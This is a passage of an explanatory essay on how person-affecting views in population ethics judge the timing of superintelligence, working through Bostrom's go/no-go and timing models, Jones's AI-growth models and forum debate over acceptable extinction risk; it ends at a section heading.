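# How different person-affecting views judge the pace of AI development

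## Who counts on a person-affecting view, and the example used throughout

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Person-affecting views in population ethics share the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, so adding a happy person to the world is not in itself an improvement. On the total view, their main rival, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare summed over everyone who ever lives, including people who will exist only because of the choice being made.

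Deciding when to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything, is a choice of this kind. Building it soon might save billions of living people from ageing and disease, but it might also kill everyone. Waiting might lower the danger, but people would keep dying in the meantime, and the delay would change which children are born. How much each of these effects matters depends on whose welfare counts, and person-affecting theorists disagree about that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adopts a "person-affecting perspective" based on the interests of people who already exist, which is only one version of the view.

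### Making people happy and making happy people

The slogan for person-affecting views comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Greaves, *Population axiology*).

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates why it matters who counts with a choice between two donations of $4,500. A malaria charity would use the money to save a child, who would then live another 70 good years. A charity working against nuclear war would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, and on the total view it is ten times as good as the first. The person-affecting reply is that the child already exists,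 while nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

This reply usually rests on two claims. The first is the person-affecting restriction, which Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, states as the claim that one distribution of welfare is better than another only if it is better for at least one person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, quotes John Broome's argument for this second claim. If living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no her for it to be worse for.

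The restriction rules out very little without the second claim. As Thornley points out, if coming into existence can be better for a person, then the total view also satisfies the restriction, because adding a happy person is better for that person. Arrhenius suspects that much of the slogan's appeal comes from the weaker idea that outcomes differ in value only where they differ in some human good. A total utilitarian can accept that idea too.

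The total view implies that for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Another, less abstract attraction of person-affecting views is that they mostly avoid any duty to create the larger population.

But "neutral" is hard to define. The obvious definition, that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, fails because of an argument by Broome that Greaves reports. Suppose we could add someone with a welfare of 5, or add the same person with a welfare of 100. If either addition would leave the world exactly as good as before, the two would be equally good, but the second is better because it is far better for the person added. Theorists have therefore mostly divided possible people into those whose welfare enters the comparison and those whose welfare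 does not, and versions of the view differ in where they draw the line.

### Clare's decision

An everyday case from Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) distinguishes most person-affecting views from one another. Clare and her partner are deciding when to have a child. If Clare conceives now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease who lives to eighty. Either life would be well worth living, but the children would be two different people because they would come from different eggs and sperm. This report calls the earlier child Ann and the later one Beth, the names in Nebel's schematic version of such a case. It also adds a bystander, Carl, whom strangers in another country will conceive next week whatever Clare does.

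On *presentism*, only people alive at the time of the decision count, so Clare and her partner count but Ann, Beth and Carl do not. If waiting would be a slight nuisance to the couple, only that nuisance matters. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism, and an example from Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates why. Parfit leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child who would have walked there whether or not he had left the glass. It seems absurd that the injury should matter less because the child did not yet exist when Parfit dropped the glass.

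On *necessitarianism*, the people who count are those who will exist whichever option the agent takes. This includes Carl and the child in the wood but still excludes Ann and Beth, since the existence of each depends on Clare's choice. Peter Singer has discussed the view with sympathy, and David Heyd has defended it. Awkwardly, who counts can depend on which options are available. Suppose Beth will certainly exist, and the only open question is whether she will get good schooling. Beth then counts, and good schooling is better. But if having no child is also an option, Beth no longer exists on every option, so her welfare doesn't count and the reason to prefer good schooling disappears. Greaves makes the same point with a three-option diagram.

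On *actualism*, perhaps the most popular of these three views according to Greaves, the people who count are those who actually exist or will exist. Clare and Carl count, but whether Ann counts depends on what Clare does. In the simple form that Greaves examines, the value of an outcome is the total welfare, in that outcome, of the people who are actual. If Clare conceives now, Ann is actual, and conceiving now was better because it gives Ann forty good years and waiting would have given her nothing. If Clare waits, Beth is actual, and by the same reasoning waiting was better. Whichever option Clare chooses is therefore the better one. Greaves considers this a serious structural fault, because which of two outcomes is better should not depend on which one comes about.

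On *comparativism*, the line moves with each comparison. When two outcomes are compared, people who exist in only one of them do not count. Arrhenius calls such people "uniquely realizable", and distinguishes a strict version, in which their welfare counts for nothing, from a soft one in which it counts for less. With only two options the strict version picks out the same people as necessitarianism. With three they come apart, as one of his cases shows, here with the welfare levels he suggests:

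| Outcome | Xavier | Yolanda | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | does not exist | 10 |

Only Yolanda exists in both A and B, and she does better in B, so B beats A. Only Zoe exists in both B and C, and she does better in C, so C beats B. Only Xavier exists in both C and A, and he does better in A, so A beats C. These verdicts form a cycle. (A necessitarian avoids it, but with the drawback that nobody counts, because nobody exists in all three outcomes.) Comparativists therefore need a further rule for choices with three or more options. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, proposes borrowing one from voting theory, where majority preferences can form similar cycles.

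In Clare's own two-option case the line falls like this:

| View | Clare | Carl | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | counts | no | no | no |
| Necessitarianism | counts | counts | no | no |
| Actualism | counts | counts | if Clare conceives now | if Clare waits |
| Strict comparativism | counts | counts | no | no |
| Total view | counts | counts | counts | counts |

### The non-identity problem

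Most people think that Clare ought to wait, but we can't explain this by saying that conceiving now would be worse for her child. It would not be worse for Ann, who would have a good life and whose only alternative is no life, and Beth would not exist to lose anything. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, waiting is not better. This is the non-identity problem, and it reaches well beyond family planning. Parfit argued that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date would never have existed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* puts the margin at split seconds. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive. This non-identity effect spreads until, after a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the alternative policy. Parfit asks his readers how many of them could claim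 that they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

Philosophers have answered in three main ways. Some accept that an outcome is no worse if different, less well-off people exist in it instead. Others, including Parfit, hold that a lower quality of life matters just as much whether it falls on the same people or on different ones. A third group thinks we have a reason to prefer that the better-off people exist, but a weaker one than if particular people stood to lose. A *narrow* person-affecting view takes the first position. It compares how the same individual fares in each outcome and gives no weight to replacing one possible person with a better-off one.

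### Two meanings of "wide"

The alternative to a narrow view is a wide one, but philosophers use "wide" for two quite different ideas. People probably confuse them because both support the verdict that Clare should wait.

The older idea, the *creation-benefit* kind of wide view, is Parfit's. He considered a principle of this sort in the 1980s, rejected it, and came back to it in his last paper. There he denies that every benefit must make someone better off than they would otherwise have been. One of his analogies is death. Being dead is not a way of being badly off, but killing harms its victim because the rest of the victim's life would have been good. Similarly, he argues, being caused to exist can be good for a person, an "existential benefit", even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Under his Wide Principle, one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits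 people less than the other would have. Conceiving Ann is therefore in one way worse than conceiving Beth, because Ann would receive forty years and Beth would have received eighty. The words "in one way" allow for other considerations to outweigh the loss.

The newer idea keeps the same account of benefits but changes who is compared with whom. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham defines a person's harm in an outcome as the gap between their welfare there and the highest welfare they have in any available outcome. The right option is the one with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. If Ann is compared only with herself, her harm is zero, because forty years is the most she could have had. So Meacham pairs people differently. Those alive at the time of the choice pair with themselves. Then as many of the remaining people as possible pair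 one to one across the two outcomes, in whatever way keeps the harm lowest. Ann pairs with Beth, so conceiving now leaves a gap of forty years and waiting leaves none, which means Clare should wait. This is the *counterpart* kind, which is what Thornley and Thomas mean by "wide".

The counterpart kind may not really be person-affecting. Thornley observes that such views are hard to reconcile with the restriction, since they require creating the better-off child even though this is better for nobody. Meacham grants that, on one reading of his proposal, a critic might call it merely "person-affecting-ish", but he finds it interesting whatever it is called. The creation-benefit kind also fits the label imperfectly, though for a different reason, because it counts adding happy people in an outcome's favour.

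The two kinds of view can disagree sharply when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. In another of Parfit's cases, everyone could live for a thousand years, but by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history would end with the present generation. By the Wide Principle, this would probably be far worse than carrying on as before, because carrying on would give so many later people the benefit of existing. Under Meacham's rule, the later people cannot be paired with anyone in the other outcome. If they exist, they are as well off as they could be, and if they do not exist, they suffer no harm. But if the people alive now give up the thousand years, they are far worse off than they could be. The rule therefore implies that they should take the long lives and let history end.

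Thomas gets a similar result with headcounts instead of pairings. In the view he sketches, he counts the welfare of everyone who exists in both outcomes, plus that of an equal number of people from each outcome who exist only in that one. If one outcome has more people, bad lives in the surplus also count, but good lives there add nothing.

### Launching now or after ten years

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive and can launch superintelligence either now or after a ten-year pause. "Launch" here means deployment as a single event, a simplification that Bostrom also makes while granting that the real process may be gradual. Launching now carries a 30% risk of human extinction. The pause cuts the risk to 15% in one version of the example (the large gain) and to 27% in the other (the small gain). If the launch succeeds, everyone then alive gets about 1,400 more years of life, which is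 Bostrom's figure for life expectancy at the death rate of a healthy young adult. If it fails, everyone dies and no more people are born. The risk figures are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

During the ten-year pause, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.62 billion in total, and about 1.3 billion children are born. These figures are roughly right. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million deaths for 2025, which is about 173,000 a day, and 132 million births. Births stay near 135 million a year for the next two decades in the United Nations projections it uses, so 1.3 billion is right to within rounding. Deaths will rise as the world ages, so 0.62 billion is a little low. The starting population is also a little low, since *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) puts the UN projection for July 2026 at 8.30 billion.

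| | Launch now | Pause, large gain | Pause, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk at launch | 30% | 15% | 27% |
| People alive today who live to see the launch | 8.2 billion | 7.58 billion | 7.58 billion |
| Children born during the pause | none | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Further years per person if the launch succeeds | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The figure of 7.58 billion is based on the assumption that everyone who dies during the pause is alive today. Some children born during the pause would die too, so this assumption slightly overstates the number of deaths among people alive today.

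The example also assumes that we can account for risk by multiplying years of life by the probability of getting them. This is standard for the total view, but Thornley calls the treatment of risk an open question for person-affecting views. Thomas partly answers it by proving that, given three principles about when two choices deserve the same treatment, a theory's verdicts in risk-free cases determine its verdicts in risky ones. When applied to his own view, this means that expected numbers and expected welfare replace the certain ones. Someone who rejects his principles could accept every definition above and still reject multiplying by probabilities.

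With multiplication in place, the comparison fits in two lines. Let N₀ be the number of people who count and are alive for a launch now, and N₁ the number who count and are alive for a launch in ten years. If r is the risk that remains after the pause, the expected years of life are:

- launch now: 0.70 × N₀ × 1,400
- launch after the pause: (1 − r) × N₁ × 1,400

Pausing and launching now yield equal expected years for the people who count when r, the extinction risk after a pause, is 1 − 0.70 × N₀ / N₁. This value is the *break-even risk*. If the pause gets the risk below it, pausing yields more expected years. The 1,400 cancels out, leaving the ratio of N₀ to N₁, which depends on who counts. A view that also gives weight to people who would come into existence after the launch needs more terms in the formula.

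Two of the simplifications bias the example in opposite directions. The example ignores the years that people live before the launch, which tilts it slightly against pausing. A pause gives most people up to ten more years whatever happens afterwards, but ten years is less than 1% of 1,400. The example also assumes that the pause removes some of the danger and adds none, which is a much more serious bias in favour of pausing. No war breaks out, no rival launches in secret, and no careless developer catches up with a careful one, although Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Every life in the example is also worth living, which sets aside for now the *procreative asymmetry*, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones.

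## Launching now or never, judged by people alive today

Bostrom starts with the simplest version of the decision. Humanity either launches superintelligence today or never builds it, with no option to pause, and only people now alive count, as presentism holds. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease, and a successful operation would add many good years.

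The model needs two estimates. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he gives them the 1,400 years used in the example above, which assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at roughly 0.07% a year. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

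(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching gives the average person more expected years than never launching if the risk, x, is below about 97%. At the illustrative risk of 30%, the average person can expect 980 years with launching and 40 without it.

Here x is the probability of extinction, not the probability that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human interests. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97%.

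### The general condition

The same comparison works with other numbers. Let m₀ be a person's annual risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ the annual risk after a successful launch. When the risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the risk, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ to the average person, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

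x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The fraction on the right is the value of the life people would otherwise have, divided by the value of the life that a successful launch would give them. The bigger the improvement, the smaller the fraction and the more risk the model tolerates. Bostrom calculates the threshold for two lifespans and three levels of quality:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
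|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing. If life is also no better than now, a launch with a 30% risk gives 42 expected years instead of 40, a small gain. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, and also on the assumption that nothing else would. If ordinary medicine could give people 200 more years without superintelligence, the threshold would drop to 86%.

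The formula also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much to a person as next year. Bostrom's later models give later years less weight. Discounting the future at 3% a year is equivalent to adding 3 percentage points to both m₀ and m₁. With equal quality of life, this lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%. That is consistent with his tables, where the best choice when safety work makes no progress, so that waiting gains nothing, is to launch immediately at a 20% risk and never to launch at a 50% risk.

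He also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they already have. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. But the curve he takes from health economics is gentle, and applying it directly to lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, without discounting, lowers the threshold only to about 93%. So the discount rate matters much more here than this kind of risk aversion.

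### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Superintelligence might bring faster economic growth as well as longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for that growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it, and should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point a 1% risk of losing everything cancels a 10% gain in consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and an extra dollar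 matters less to them.

How fast the ratio rises depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how sharply extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years of AI use and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and every doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it. The ratio then reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. The result also depends on the annual risk. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, using the AI is worthwhile only while the ratio is below five. The ratio is already six, so society should not use the AI at all.

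Jones's second model is closer to the go/no-go choice. Society either adopts AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or carries on with 2% annual growth. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI brings 10% annual growth, and if it brings a "singularity", which in this model means infinite consumption at once. He calculates each case with and without a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

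| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7% because welfare has a ceiling not far above today's level. If γ is 2 and we score death as zero, the average American's welfare is 6 today and the ceiling is 7. Unlimited consumption therefore adds just a sixth to the value of being alive, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that anyway.

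Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change people's chances of being alive. This supports Bostrom's decision to focus on lifespan. It also weakens any argument that relies mainly on prosperity to justify a risky launch, at least for people who are already well off.

Jones's cut-offs of 25% to 30% are still far below Bostrom's 97%, partly because Jones assumes a twofold gain in life expectancy, compared with Bostrom's 35-fold gain, and partly because he discounts the future at a net rate of 1% a year. Applying that discount rate to Bostrom's two death rates lowers the cut-off from 97% to about 69%.

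Jones's social planner, however, also counts everyone born later, so it is not a presentist. Counting future people makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate so that the future weighs more cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. In Jones's simple example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. This doubles the population at any given time, so a planner who does not discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction to get it.

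### Killing most people for certain

Both models treat a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of that fraction of people. Jones acknowledges that in his model a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the death of 10% of the population, and that many people feel there is a difference. Bostrom says in a footnote that we could read his risk figure as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill.

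A critic on LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, used this footnote to construct a hypothetical deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years of life each. Averaged over everyone alive today, that is 42 years each, which is more than 40. Under the go/no-go model, the deal is therefore worth taking, though nearly everyone would find it horrifying.

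The critic argued that the original gamble is even worse than this massacre, because the survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should therefore reject the gamble if they reject the massacre. The critic was willing to adjust the details to make the massacre as fair as possible, for example by choosing the victims at random or keeping families and friends together.

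Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The model also ignores how the years are distributed and whether each extra year is worth less than the one before. He suggested two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes score the same. And although a random draw gives everyone the same chance, it leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes as well as chances.

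The point about equality blocks the critic's argument. A person who cares about equal outcomes can consistently think the massacre worse than the gamble, so rejecting the massacre does not commit them to rejecting the gamble. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because launching superintelligence is also an act, and people would do it knowing the risk. Still, the objection shows that presentism alone does not support adding up years of life. Presentism is a view about whose interests count and leaves open how to combine them, so a presentist can refuse to sacrifice 97 people for three very long lives.

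### What living people want besides more years

In a comment on Bostrom's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting quality-adjusted years leaves out other things ordinary people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought the surgery analogy hid this omission, because a real patient would decide whether to have surgery based on their own wishes, while in the paper a utilitarian planner seems to decide for everyone.

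Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the paper's perspective to that of someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing other people to do so. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. When Bostrom pointed out that the restriction to "existing people" is in the title, Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity. He was confident that practically all elected politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

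Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth about ethics. He sees it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories have votes according to how plausible they are. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

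But this wish belongs in the presentist analysis as well, because living people are the ones who have it. Suppose, as an illustration, that the average living person cares about humanity continuing as much as they care about h extra years of their own life. Suppose also that humanity continues if it never launches or if the launch succeeds. Never launching is then worth 40 + h, and launching is worth (1 − x) × (1,400 + h). The launch is better when

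x < 1,360 / (1,400 + h)

If h is 40, meaning that humanity's survival matters to people as much as the rest of their own lives, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. Lowering it to 30% would take an h of over 3,100 years. With a 3% discount rate, however, the 40 and 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 18 and 33 years, and a discounted h of about 15 is enough to lower the threshold to 30%. So people who discount the future at this rate, and who care about humanity's survival nearly as much as about the rest of their own lives, have reason to reject a launch if the risk is above 30%.

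None of this gives future people a claim of their own. If nobody alive cared whether humanity continued, h would be zero and the formula would reduce to the original. The argument does require a view about what makes a life go well. If only experiences matter, the end of humanity can be bad for someone only through what they experience of it. It can be bad for them in a further way if a person's life also goes better when the world turns out as they wanted. A presentist can hold either view.

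Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and took part in the same discussion, argued that h is small. He pointed out that birth rates are falling across the world, political debate is mostly about people now alive, and governments have let emissions rise for decades despite concern about the climate. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider human extinction "uniquely bad" when asked about it in the simplest way. He accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but thought this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or saving their parents.

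Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste, and that they neglect the far future mainly because it is hard to predict. Bostrom sided with Barnett on this point, noting that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on such long-term projects and leave later generations with large debts.

I think Barnett's evidence shows less than he wants it to. People may have few children because children are expensive, not because they don't care whether anyone has them. Someone can also think that extinction is not uniquely bad and still give up a great deal to prevent it. But the formula needs the number of years of their own lives that people would trade for humanity's survival, and Habryka's examples don't provide it.

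The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people would take the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He guesses, without survey data, that most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of launching could reply that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a risk of that size on everyone for their own benefit. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Consent is a separate issue from welfare, because people might have a right to refuse a launch even if it would be good for nearly everybody.

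Kulveit and Häggström both accuse the paper of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer suggests a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under criticism. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only from a person-affecting perspective. A reader who remembers the analogy but forgets the opening pages would come away with a much stronger claim than the models can support.

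### Barnett's case for acceleration

Unlike Bostrom, Barnett recommends a policy. He wants AI development to go faster, mainly because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. In other areas of policy, he argues, we do not make terrible sacrifices today for the sake of benefits over the next billion years, because nobody can predict effects that far ahead.

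The usual objection is that extinction would be an exception, since it would predictably destroy everything that humanity might otherwise achieve. Barnett answers that this is true of an asteroid, which could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that had killed humanity would still exist and might build a civilisation of their own. He calls such an outcome an absolute disaster for the people it killed, but in his view it would not clearly be an astronomical loss that outweighs every other consideration. He therefore thinks we should weigh the danger to living people against the benefits to them. He adds that the danger and the benefits go together, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure diseases and perhaps ageing.

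Barnett's argument reaches the presentist comparison differently, and is weaker in some respects. A presentist ignores future civilisations on principle, whereas Barnett has to assume that a civilisation of AIs could be worth roughly as much as a human one, which depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and what they would value. He thinks it is arbitrary to prefer the human species for its own sake. One critic replied that they simply value human civilisation more and saw no reason to apologise for it. If many living people share this preference, it belongs in h even on Barnett's own approach, because replacement by AIs would frustrate it.

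His conclusion also depends on his belief that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it, since technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use rather than pauses. He has said that a high chance of extinction, such as one above 50%, would make delay rational even for people thinking only of themselves. His case for acceleration therefore allows much less risk than the 97% threshold might suggest.

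### Who gains most from a launch

An average hides large differences between people. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have fewer years to lose, and that the poor and the miserable have less to lose in each year. In the go/no-go model, age hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years. Someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 99.4%, and someone with 60 years left up to 95.7%. But if AI adds only 20 years, the thresholds fall to 71% and 25%, so a launch with a 30% risk would be good for the first person and bad for the second.

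Jones finds a similar divide between rich and poor. In his first model, with γ at 2 and a 2% risk of extinction per year of use, people should refuse to use AI if a year of life is worth more than five times what they consume in a year. For an American with average consumption, the ratio is six, so that person should refuse. For someone living on half as much, it is 2.5, so that person should accept.

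These differences matter more on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off tend to gain more from success and lose less from failure. The sick and the elderly are also less able to wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, which gives their citizens more years to lose, but Bostrom argues that their shorter life expectancy outweighs this. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer years left.

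It is harder to settle whether the old really are worse off, since they have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to help. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and it seems wrong to give it to the child simply for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, including the years still to come. In rich countries this comparison again favours speed, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people who are now about 80. In poor countries, where many children die in infancy, he thinks the effect is unclear.

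The main exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, a young person could lose a lot from a launch and gain little except a better quality of life, while an old person has little at stake either way. Prioritarians would then shift their concern to the young, and Bostrom concedes that this would justify much more caution.

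He argues that the view rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, even in poor health. But the patients were weighing months within a single year, so their answers are not evidence about whether a healthy person would value their six-hundredth year as much as their thirtieth.

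## Waiting for safer AI while living people die

Most people who worry about AI want to build it later, when it is safer. For a presentist, waiting has one large drawback, because everyone who dies in the meantime cannot benefit from it. In the surgery analogy, a patient who delays the operation in the hope of a safer method may die of the disease first. Bostrom's timing model calculates how long the wait should be.

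### How the timing model works

As in the go/no-go model, everyone's yearly risk of death is m₀ (2.5%) until the launch and m₁ (about 0.07%) after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety research removes a constant fraction of that danger each year. A launch after t years therefore carries a risk of

P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. A person alive today can then expect this many more years of life:

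E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes it less likely that the person sees the launch and more likely that the launch goes well. The best date is the one at which these two effects cancel out, and setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives

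t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the answer is zero or negative, launching immediately is best.

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Launching today gives 700 expected years. The formula gives a best wait of about 8.8 years. By then the risk has fallen to 32%, a fifth of the people alive today have died, and the expected total is about 774 years. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 11%, but more than half of today's people would be dead and the expected total would be only 611 years.

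The best date is not much better than the dates around it. In the same case, waiting 21 years gives 704 expected years, 9% fewer than the best date, and nearly halves the extinction risk at launch, from 32% to 17%. A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's post reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and every launch date in the paper's basic table moved back by at least four years. Wanting humanity to continue barely changed the go/no-go threshold, but it can have a large effect on timing.

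### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

The same condition can be written as a level of risk. It is best to launch as soon as the risk falls to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The initial risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people must wait to reach the threshold, but not where the threshold is. If safety never improves, r is zero and P* is 97%, the same as in the go/no-go model. Faster progress lowers the threshold, because each year of waiting then buys more safety. These are the results for six rates of progress:

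| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

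(The paper's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. The commenter who reran the model spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little safety, so they should launch at once unless the initial risk is extreme. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough to remove nearly all the danger. With an initial risk of 50%, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when research removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year.

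Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It has the same trade-off but aims to maximise the chance that humanity survives. The only drawback of waiting is therefore the yearly risk that something other than AI causes human extinction, and individual deaths from old age do not count. If this background risk is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Binder's model is when the AI risk is about 1%. With the same rate of progress, the best time in Bostrom's model is when the risk is 19%. Nearly all of the difference arises because Bostrom uses a person's yearly risk of death, which is 25 times higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

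Binder concluded that a safety technique could increase the total danger if some actors care mainly about their own survival. For example, a government that feared nuclear war might put its own yearly risk at 1% and be willing to launch AI at a risk of about 9%. If researchers then published a technique that cut the AI risk from 15% to 8%, the government might launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to keep waiting.

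### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

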